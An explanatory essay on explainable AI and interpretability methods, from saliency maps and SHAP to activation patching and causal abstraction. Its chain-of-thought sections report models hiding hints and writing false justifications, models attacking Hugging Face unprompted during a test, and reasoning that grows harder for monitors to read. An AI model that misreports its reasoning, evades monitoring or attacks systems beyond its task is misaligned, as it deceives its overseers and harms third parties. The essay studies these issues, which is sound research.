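Giving doctors an explanation with a prediction may not improve their decisions, and may even make them worse. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reviews the available techniques and finds various ways they can mislead decisions about individual patients. MIT News quotes the researchers as saying that these techniques can broadly describe how a system works, but their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing a system thoroughly, both on its own kind of data and on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use.

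A bright patch over a lung on a saliency map, often called a heat map, shows where the network found something, but not whether it responded to diseased tissue or to a cable lying across the patient's chest. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will naturally assume it was diseased tissue. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call this false impression of understanding the system better "ersatz understanding".

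Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a comparison in which heat maps for chest X-rays were consistently worse than human radiologists at locating signs of disease. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it doesn't settle whether they are faithful to the network. A map that misses the disease may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on another part of the image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* similarly criticises heat maps for often highlighting surgical staples and pen marks, but if the network really relied on the staples, the map is accurate. A map that happens to highlight the tumour is more dangerous, because it makes a bad prediction look well founded.

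To find out whether explanations help, researchers can give one group of doctors predictions alone and another group the same predictions with explanations. They need to include some wrong predictions and count how often each group accepts them. Suppose that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that a doctor who rejects a wrong prediction always finds the right answer. The results might look like this:

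| Doctors see | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| predictions alone | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
| predictions with explanations | 78 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 of 100 |

The explanations did not change the number of correct decisions, but the doctors now accept far more of the model's mistakes. A study that reported only the last column would miss this over-reliance. If the model later became less accurate, the second group's decisions would suffer more.

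There is some evidence that real explanations have effects of this kind. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes a study by researchers from Cornell University, IBM and the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which people both with and without a background in AI tended to trust AI systems too much and to misinterpret the explanations.

Many medical researchers have not examined whether accurate predictions also need explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found no study in which clinicians had comprehensively validated the explanations. Studies with explanations generally did not test whether these changed or improved anyone's decisions. The two studies that compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement used no explicit explanation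 method. In this field, at least, there is very little evidence that explanations make AI safer for patients.

All this counts more against current explanations than against reasons in general. A heat map that misleads doctors is no evidence that a correct account of the network's features would also mislead them. But anyone who proposes such an account now has to show that it helps people make better decisions.

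### Prediction and understanding can conflict

Scientists may want an explanation even when it would not improve any decision. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, examines models that predict how strongly a neuron in the brain will respond to a stimulus or a movement. Older models of this kind were often simple sums. For a neuron in the visual system, one might write:

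response = 2 × light in the centre − light in the surround

Anyone can see, without calculating particular cases, that more light in the centre strengthens the response and more light around it weakens it. The philosopher Henk de Regt, following the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman, judges whether a theory is intelligible by whether scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An oracle that predicted every observation but gave no indication of how would fail this test.

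The simple models predicted well only under restricted laboratory conditions. Artificial neural networks predict far better because they can approximate almost any relationship between stimulus and response, but the relationship they find is encoded in their weights and hard to extract. Chirimuuta argues that the goals of prediction and understanding have been diverging in this part of neuroscience for about two decades. Which goal matters more depends on the purpose. A paralysed patient with a robotic arm needs a program that decodes brain signals accurately, but that program is much less useful to a scientist who wants to know what the motor cortex encodes, which is still controversial.

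Chirimuuta does not extend the conclusion to all modelling in neuroscience. She also argues that understanding often comes from idealisations that are not literally true. If so, part of the conflict is unavoidable, because the features that make a model easy to understand may also make it less accurate. But intelligibility depends on what scientists know and can do, so a network that is opaque now may become easier to understand.

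*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the gravitational forces, the results were nonsense, and the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they looked at. The model is good enough for someone who only needs the positions, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to apply the same law to a falling apple.

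The essay also concedes that the public pays for science mainly because of its practical benefits. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins with extraordinary accuracy, even though it gives people no theory they can reason with.

### When accuracy suffices

Tested accuracy is enough when conditions stay much as they were during the tests, people notice mistakes quickly, and each mistake does little harm. Sorting letters by postcode meets all three conditions. Strongly meeting one condition can also make up for falling short on another. For example, spammers keep changing their methods, but users notice a failing filter within hours, and engineers can retrain it.

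An independent check can reduce the risk of acting on an opaque prediction, even in medicine. A team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A clinical trial can test such a suggestion before doctors rely on it, so a bad suggestion wastes money and time but need not harm many patients. The accompanying explanation, a diagram of how the drug acts on certain proteins, could help researchers decide which candidates to try first.

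Accuracy is a poor guide when mistakes go unrecorded. A lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so the lender's records don't show which refusals were wrong. Similarly, the data in the pneumonia project didn't show how much danger patients would have been in without treatment.

Rare but disastrous errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system makes no serious mistake in 1,000 independent test cases, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, follows from

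(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 0.3%. Among a million patients that would mean 3,000 serious mistakes, and the calculation assumes that those patients resemble the ones in the test. Before a hospital uses such a system on its own authority, it has good reason to ask what the predictions rest on. If nobody can answer, the hospital can still use the system for suggestions that a doctor is able to check.

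## Why look inside the network instead of taking another route to reasons?

A hospital that wants to know what a model's predictions depend on has easier options than working out what thousands of directions inside a neural network mean. It can change parts of the input and see how the output changes. If it uses a language model, staff can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Or the hospital can insist from the start on a model that people can follow. People who want to look inside a network therefore have to show that these options leave something out.

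### Scoring the parts of an input

Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly and the others stay the same. For an input x and an output S, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the gradient explanation as

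E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If raising the brightness of one pixel by 0.01 raises the "cat" score by 0.05, the gradient for that pixel is 5. A saliency map displays these values for every pixel.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a smoke alarm's score rises with the density of smoke but never goes above 1. In a room full of smoke, slightly more or less smoke makes no difference to the score, so the gradient is zero even though the smoke is the only reason for the alarm. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along the path from a baseline, such as a room without smoke, to the actual input.

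LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation, but at best they describe how the network behaves near that one input.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a lender's network scores an applicant from 0 to 100 using only income and debts. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, fills in a missing input with values from other applicants. The average scores might be:

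| Inputs taken from this applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 20 |
| income only | 50 |
| debts only | 30 |
| both | 90 |

Adding the income raises the score by 30 if we add it first and by 60 if we add it after the debts. The income's Shapley value is the average, 45. The debts add 10 or 40, depending on the order, so their value is 25. Together the two values make 70, the difference between 90 and 20. With more inputs, we average over every possible order. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of orders.

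Such scores can reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring system for which the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" is important. That would alarm an employer even without data on applicants' gender. Similarly, high scores in the corner of a scan would have exposed the scanner mark. This assumes that the scores are faithful, meaning they describe what the network computed.

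### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 steps, and recomputed the maps after each step. The plain gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, which marks regions of the picture using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way.

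They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. People see the outline of a bird and find it a sensible reason for the answer "bird". Integrated gradients were misleading in a different way. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so in an image of a digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the network does, and the digit remains visible. After several steps of randomisation the bird was still recognisable,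 although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. In its experiments, each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. This weakens the case against that method but does little to restore confidence in saliency maps in general, because a map can pass by depending on the weights and still describe them wrongly. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like.

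Another test of saliency maps is whether they help people predict what a network will do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite two such experiments. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the other, they improved predictions for new pictures only weakly.

### What an attribution leaves open

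*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably answer the questions people use them for. The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients both are. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline, as the 45 and 25 did in the loan example. It is linear if, whenever a network adds up a separate term for each input, each input's score depends only on its own term.

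Both properties sound harmless, but they have an awkward consequence. If a network has only one input, completeness forces the score to be the output minus the average output. Consider two networks that judge applicants by income alone:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at €38,000 | 58 | 62 |
| Score at €40,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Score at €42,000 | 62 | 58 |
| Average over all applicants | 50 | 50 |
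| Attribution at €40,000 | +10 | +10 |

An applicant who earns €40,000 gets the same explanation from networks A and B: her income counted in her favour by 10 points. But a raise would help her with network A and hurt her with network B. Attributions of this kind compare her with other applicants, but she wanted to know what would happen if she changed something.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many inputs under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range of changes that interests the user. Second, the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions are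 right. Under these assumptions, using attributions to tell rising networks from falling ones, or to tell whether a network is sensitive to an input at all, is in the worst case no better than tossing a coin.

Networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of pictures. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on pictures. The picture experiments scored single pixels, which few people want explained, and the methods may do better on larger regions than these results suggest.

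They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ten pixels that might contain a watermark affect a diagnosis. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without raising false alarms. This takes little compute for a small network, but someone has to suspect the watermark before they can test for it.

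Despite these results, attribution methods remain in wide use. Madsen and colleagues report that companies, including insurers and lenders, mostly rely on explanations computed after training. Researchers also routinely use the 2018 tests to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies them to its own maps. An attribution can still be a useful hint about what to test next, but a loan officer should not tell an applicant to raise or lower anything because of one.

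### Asking the model

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Nothing guarantees that these steps describe what determined the answer, because the model also produces them by predicting tokens. They can still look like the kind of reason that a saliency map cannot provide, since they are in words and often follow a sequence.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written steps include what determined its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model answers C. If the written steps now derive C from chemistry and never mention the professor, they omit the hint that changed the answer.

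In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models then often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

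Both models are old by now, and two models are a small sample. Young repeated the experiment on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and his own versions of the hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases. Rounded to whole percentages, these are the rates for seven of the twelve:

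| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The percentages depend heavily on the measure. A keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning actually depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by one measure and seventh by the other. No human labelled the cases to check which measure was more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 also did far better than in 2025, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge more generous, or because the model had since changed.

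How often models disclosed a hint also depended on its type. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, the reasoning acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and the professor in 53.9%. When the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%. A model's size was almost unrelated to how often it disclosed hints.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The gap may not show suppression, because a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning.

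Another weakness of the hint experiment is that it may overstate how often written reasoning is unfaithful. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. But researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model switching its line of argument to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

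### Is written reasoning still useful?

A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot even if it sometimes omits the decisive factor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, though they concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The approach proved useful in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own during a test. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, according to the policy expert Peter Wildeford in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026).

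Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity might not last, and the news since then has mostly supported them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was still fairly encouraging, reporting that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and in other evaluations Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

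By November OpenAI expected the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Better training on text and some changes in architecture improve the first ability, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but infers from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. In December *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

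A change in architecture could make part of the reasoning unreadable. According to Kahn, Astra uses a "looped" transformer for part of its computation, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes the next token. Each pass can be a step of reasoning that exists only as a list of numbers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

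Written reasoning can make supervision worse. Exame reports a simulated security test by the AI Security Institute in which one model checked records of another model's actions. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't state how many records were checked or why the checking model missed more violations with the reasoning. A plausible explanation may make a model less likely to flag a violation, much as a heat map reassures a doctor. In other published tests, however, the reasoning helped monitors notice problems they had otherwise missed.

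### Building a readable model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, where decisions have serious consequences, people should build models they can read instead of using opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. As Madsen and colleagues summarise the view, only models designed to be explained can be explained, and relying on any others is too risky.

Suppose LIME or some other method produces a readable stand-in that matches a network's output in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the stand-in explains an answer the network did not give. Even when the outputs match, the two may have reached them in different ways. A short list of rules or an additive model like the one for pneumonia avoids both problems, because people read the same model that makes the prediction.

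Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate in practice. The pneumonia project gives both sides some support, since logistic regression was much less accurate than the neural networks on one set of patients but only slightly less accurate on another. A readable model is well worth trying first when the inputs are a few dozen meaningful measurements. When the inputs are pixels or tokens, a rule can be short and still explain nothing, such as a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,817.

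Concept bottleneck models try to deal with such inputs. A network first estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second, usually simple step computes the prediction from these estimates alone. For a skin lesion, the second step might be

score = 2 × asymmetry + 3 × irregular border + 1 × varied colour

If the network estimates these concepts at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 3.2. Unlike with an ordinary network, a doctor who sees that the border is clearly irregular can correct the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 5.6.

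But someone has to choose the concepts and usually label many pictures with them. If the list leaves out something that matters for the diagnosis, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its estimates of the listed concepts. For example, the exact decimals of a 0.83 estimate for "irregular border" could carry information about something else. And the network that estimates the concepts is as opaque as any other. It might give a high estimate for "irregular border" because a surgeon drew ink around the lesion, and the readable formula would then present that mistake as a medical reason.

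Madsen and colleagues raise this objection against many supposedly readable networks. Some of these networks answer a question by assembling a small program that anyone can follow, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". But each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the step labelled "filter" actually filters. Earlier language models computed attention weights that seemed to show which words mattered. But the weights applied to internal vectors in which another part of the network had already mixed the words together, so a high weight at a word's position did not necessarily mean that the word mattered.

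In late 2025, OpenAI researchers tried a different approach to readability, training small transformers in which most of the weights were exactly zero. Each neuron in these weight-sparse transformers is connected to only a few others, so a person has far fewer connections to trace. The researchers still had to work out what the parts represented. These models also need much more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so they are more useful for studying how small networks work than for replacing large ones.

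Even where a readable model would be good enough, there are practical obstacles to using one. Madsen and colleagues point out that most companies lack the expertise to develop such a model and buy general-purpose networks that someone else has trained. Rudin's supporters reply that these companies are being short-sighted and that the law may eventually force them to change. This reply is strong for a lender with a table of incomes and debts. But rule lists and additive models do not write programs or hold conversations, so the reply does not help people who need an explanation from the language models already in use.

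### When the network already exists

Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint shows that the sentence about the professor made it switch from B to C, and a good attribution method would point to the same sentence. Neither method shows how the model used that sentence. It may have treated the professor's opinion as evidence, or it may have learned to agree with whatever the user seems to want to hear. Only the first would be a good reason to believe C. The model's written reasoning might give either explanation, or neither, and we could not assume it was accurate.

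More experiments on the input would help. If the model switches just as readily when the sentence mentions a hairdresser, expertise explains little of the switch. But each experiment tests one guess, and the sentence may have several effects at once. If the network has an internal feature for expert opinion and another for what the user wants, researchers who found them could see which was active. They could then switch one off and check whether the answer went back to B.

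However, a feature with a neat label can be as tempting to trust as a heat map. Leavitt and Morcos criticise research on single neurons and research on saliency for much the same reasons. In both fields, people too often trusted intuitively appealing pictures without testing whether the network relied on what they showed.

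## What would it take to justify a prediction by internal features?

Identifying what caused a prediction explains it, but justifying the prediction also requires showing that the cause is a good reason to believe it.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) presents the distinction as a triangle between a network, a human interpretation of it, and reality. The network is accurate if its outputs match reality. The interpretation is faithful if it captures the network's mechanism, so that changing the network in line with the interpretation has the expected effect. Together, these do not establish that the mechanism itself matches reality, which the paper calls correctness. The tumour network that relied on a scanner mark is accurate at the first hospital, and an interpretation that names the mark is faithful, but the mechanism is not correct.

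An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to the network. Even an explanation that predicts every output can be wrong about the mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the network. For example, someone who thought that the small transformer for clock arithmetic adds and carries like a person would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about its steps, because it uses waves.

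Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that gives only predictions to an oracle. We can believe an oracle because it has been right before, but that reason has nothing to do with the content of the prophecy. If an AI system recommends a stock, its track record won't do much to reassure an investor who suspects that the system has its own aims. She would rather have reasons based on the company's business, which she can check. Reliabilists such as Durán and Jongsma would accept a good enough track record as a reason to believe the prediction.

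An explanation by internal features justifies a prediction if it meets four conditions:

1. The label describes the feature correctly.
2. The network used the feature to produce this particular output.
3. The named features account for most of the output.
4. The features are sound reasons for the output in the field concerned.

Experiments on the network can provide evidence about whether a feature's label is correct, whether the network uses the feature, and how much of the output the feature accounts for. Only people who know the subject of the prediction can judge whether the feature is a sound reason for it.

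### A diagnosis with three features

Suppose a network for chest X-rays reports a disease whenever its score exceeds 2.0. On one patient's X-ray, researchers find three active features: a lung opacity (a pale patch where the lung should look dark), a scanner mark, and a clear margin around the patch, which counts against the disease. Each feature contributes its activation times a weight to the score. All the numbers are invented.

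| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung opacity | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| scanner mark | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| clear margin | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| unexplained remainder | | | 0.4 |
| total | | | 3.5 |

The network reports the disease, but without the scanner mark the score would have been 1.7 and the network would not have reported it. If the labels are right, this explanation is faithful, and it shows that the prediction was not justified. The patient may still be ill. But the doctor can already see the opacity, and the network would not have diagnosed the disease from the opacity without the mark.

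Removing the opacity instead would leave 1.9, which also reverses the decision. A company selling the network could therefore truthfully say that the diagnosis depends on the lung opacity, and show this with an experiment. Doctors would find this plausible. To avoid being misled, they would also have to ask about the other features, especially those the company would not want to find.

The unexplained remainder is only about 11% of the total, but its share matters less than whether it could change the decision. The opacity and the margin contribute 1.3, and adding the whole remainder raises this to only 1.7, which is too low for the diagnosis. If the remainder were 0.8, the score without the mark would be 2.1, which is high enough, and the diagnosis would rest partly on something nobody had identified.

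A reliabilist might object that the mark is a good reason at a hospital where it nearly always matches the diagnosis. But it may match only because doctors already suspected that the marked patients were ill. The network's answer then reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and if she treats it as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice.

### Switching a feature off

In the invented example, subtraction shows what would happen without the mark because the contributions add up. In a real network, most features act through later layers, so researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they run the network on the X-ray and record the score. Then they run it again, setting the feature's activation to zero before the remaining layers use it. If the score falls from 3.5 to 1.7, the network depended on the feature for this X-ray.

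If switching off a feature leaves the score unchanged, the network may still have used that feature. Suppose a second feature also detects the mark but affects the score only when the first is inactive. When researchers switch off the first, the second keeps the score the same, and they wrongly conclude that the mark is irrelevant. Networks do contain such backups. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, cites work on attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the main ones, and on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

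Ablation can also make a feature look more relevant than it is, because the neuron may never be zero in normal use. Yavuz demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose between two capitals for a given country. He measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

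When Yavuz gave the same neurons the activations they had on other questions, however, the margin hardly moved. Their activations were nearly constant, at about 2.5, and typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question. Most researchers would have taken the earlier result as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but it showed only that the model needed a signal that carried no detectable information about any particular country.

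Researchers can guard against this mistake by replacing an activation with its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, rather than with zero.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching builds on this idea. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention.

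*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. If it still answers "Rome", *PatchLens* infers that the relevant information was elsewhere. However, the model could also still answer "Rome" because a backup mechanism compensated for the replaced activation.

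*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching can work in either direction. For the X-ray, researchers could cover the scanner mark and run the network on both versions of the picture. Copying the mark feature's activation from the covered run into the original run tests whether the feature was necessary for the diagnosis. Copying it from the original run into the covered run tests whether the feature is sufficient. Because the two pictures differ only in the mark, the copied activation is unlikely to carry much else.

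A patch may work for the wrong reason when the inputs are less closely matched. Yavuz also gave two-step questions to three models with one to two billion parameters each. One question goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as the main character. On 26 of 32 questions, the models then began their answer with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

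The neurons seem to carry the intermediate step. But copying in activations from a completely different two-step question also removed most of the models' preference for the right answer, typically 85 to 92%. Part of the effect therefore came simply from disrupting the activations, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step.

Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur together. Suppose neuron A responds to the scanner mark but no later layer reads it, while neuron B strongly affects the diagnosis but is zero on every real X-ray. A picture with the mark gives activations (2, 0) and one without it gives (0, 0). A researcher who thinks the direction (1, 1) encodes the mark copies only the position along that direction from the marked picture to the unmarked one. This changes the unmarked picture's activations to (1, 1), which have the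 same sum as the marked picture's. Neuron B is now active, so the diagnosis changes. The researcher concludes that the network uses the mark, even though neither neuron ever passes information about it to the diagnosis.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Makelov and colleagues found that patching of this kind can create illusions by activating alternative pathways. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who use patching rely on several assumptions they rarely state, including that the patch does not activate dormant circuits.

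### Pushing a feature up or down

Researchers steer a network by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. In the dense code for fur, wheels and water, a picture of wheels gave (−2, 1, 2), and the direction for fur was (2, 2, 1). Adding the two gives (0, 3, 3), which is what a dog in a car would produce. If the output then changes to "animal", the direction can influence the output in the way we would expect from its label. This does not show that the network used the direction on any ordinary picture. If the output changes only when we add ten times the fur direction, the activations are (18, 21, 12), which no real picture would produce.

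Hornischer and Leitgeb tried something close to steering on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. For each picture, they chose the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. They replaced each neuron's activation *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* was the neuron's average activation. A neuron with an average of 1 and an activation of 2 would be set to −5. The network then changed its answer every time, except on pictures of a 1.

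Pushing neurons this far might disrupt almost any answer, so this result is weaker than it looks. Making the network name a particular wrong digit was much harder, but an even stronger push to the neurons that favoured that digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. These successes are better evidence that Hornischer and Leitgeb had interpreted the neurons correctly, because disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the chosen digit so often.

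### Matching a network to an algorithm

These interventions test one feature or group of neurons at a time. Causal abstraction tests whether a whole explanation, written as a simple algorithm, describes what the network does. Researchers assign each intermediate step of the algorithm to a part of the network, change both in corresponding ways, and check whether their outputs still match.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think its algorithm is to add the first two and then add the third. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. Then they repeat the first run, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from the second run. The same swap in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, so it gives 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes this test if the network also answers 12. If the activations held only the second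 number, the network would answer 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The result depends on how freely researchers may match activations to steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The untrained models could not do this task, but they found mappings with an accuracy of 100%, in effect because the mappings themselves solved it.

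Researchers can avoid this result by using only linear mappings, which are essentially weighted sums, but they will then miss anything the network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. More encouragingly, they found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training went on. Researchers may therefore learn something about the network from how complex the mapping has to be, even when they can't from its accuracy alone.

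Researchers can also run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If an explanation fits the trained network better than any of 20 random copies, that result would happen by chance at most 1 time in 21, or just under 5%. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions.

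Causal abstraction also has trouble with partial explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, under the definition of causal abstraction, an algorithm either is or is not an abstraction of a network. The explanation of the X-ray diagnosis would fail because it leaves part of the score unexplained, even though it tells the doctor what she most needs to know. An accuracy score allows for degrees of success, but it does not show whether the failures matter.

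### Do networks contain reasons?

Anyone who looks for reasons inside a network assumes they exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption. They think that a network can predict new cases well only if it has learned some of the structure of the world, and that its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs. Researchers try to extract this explanation, much as physicists infer particles they cannot see.

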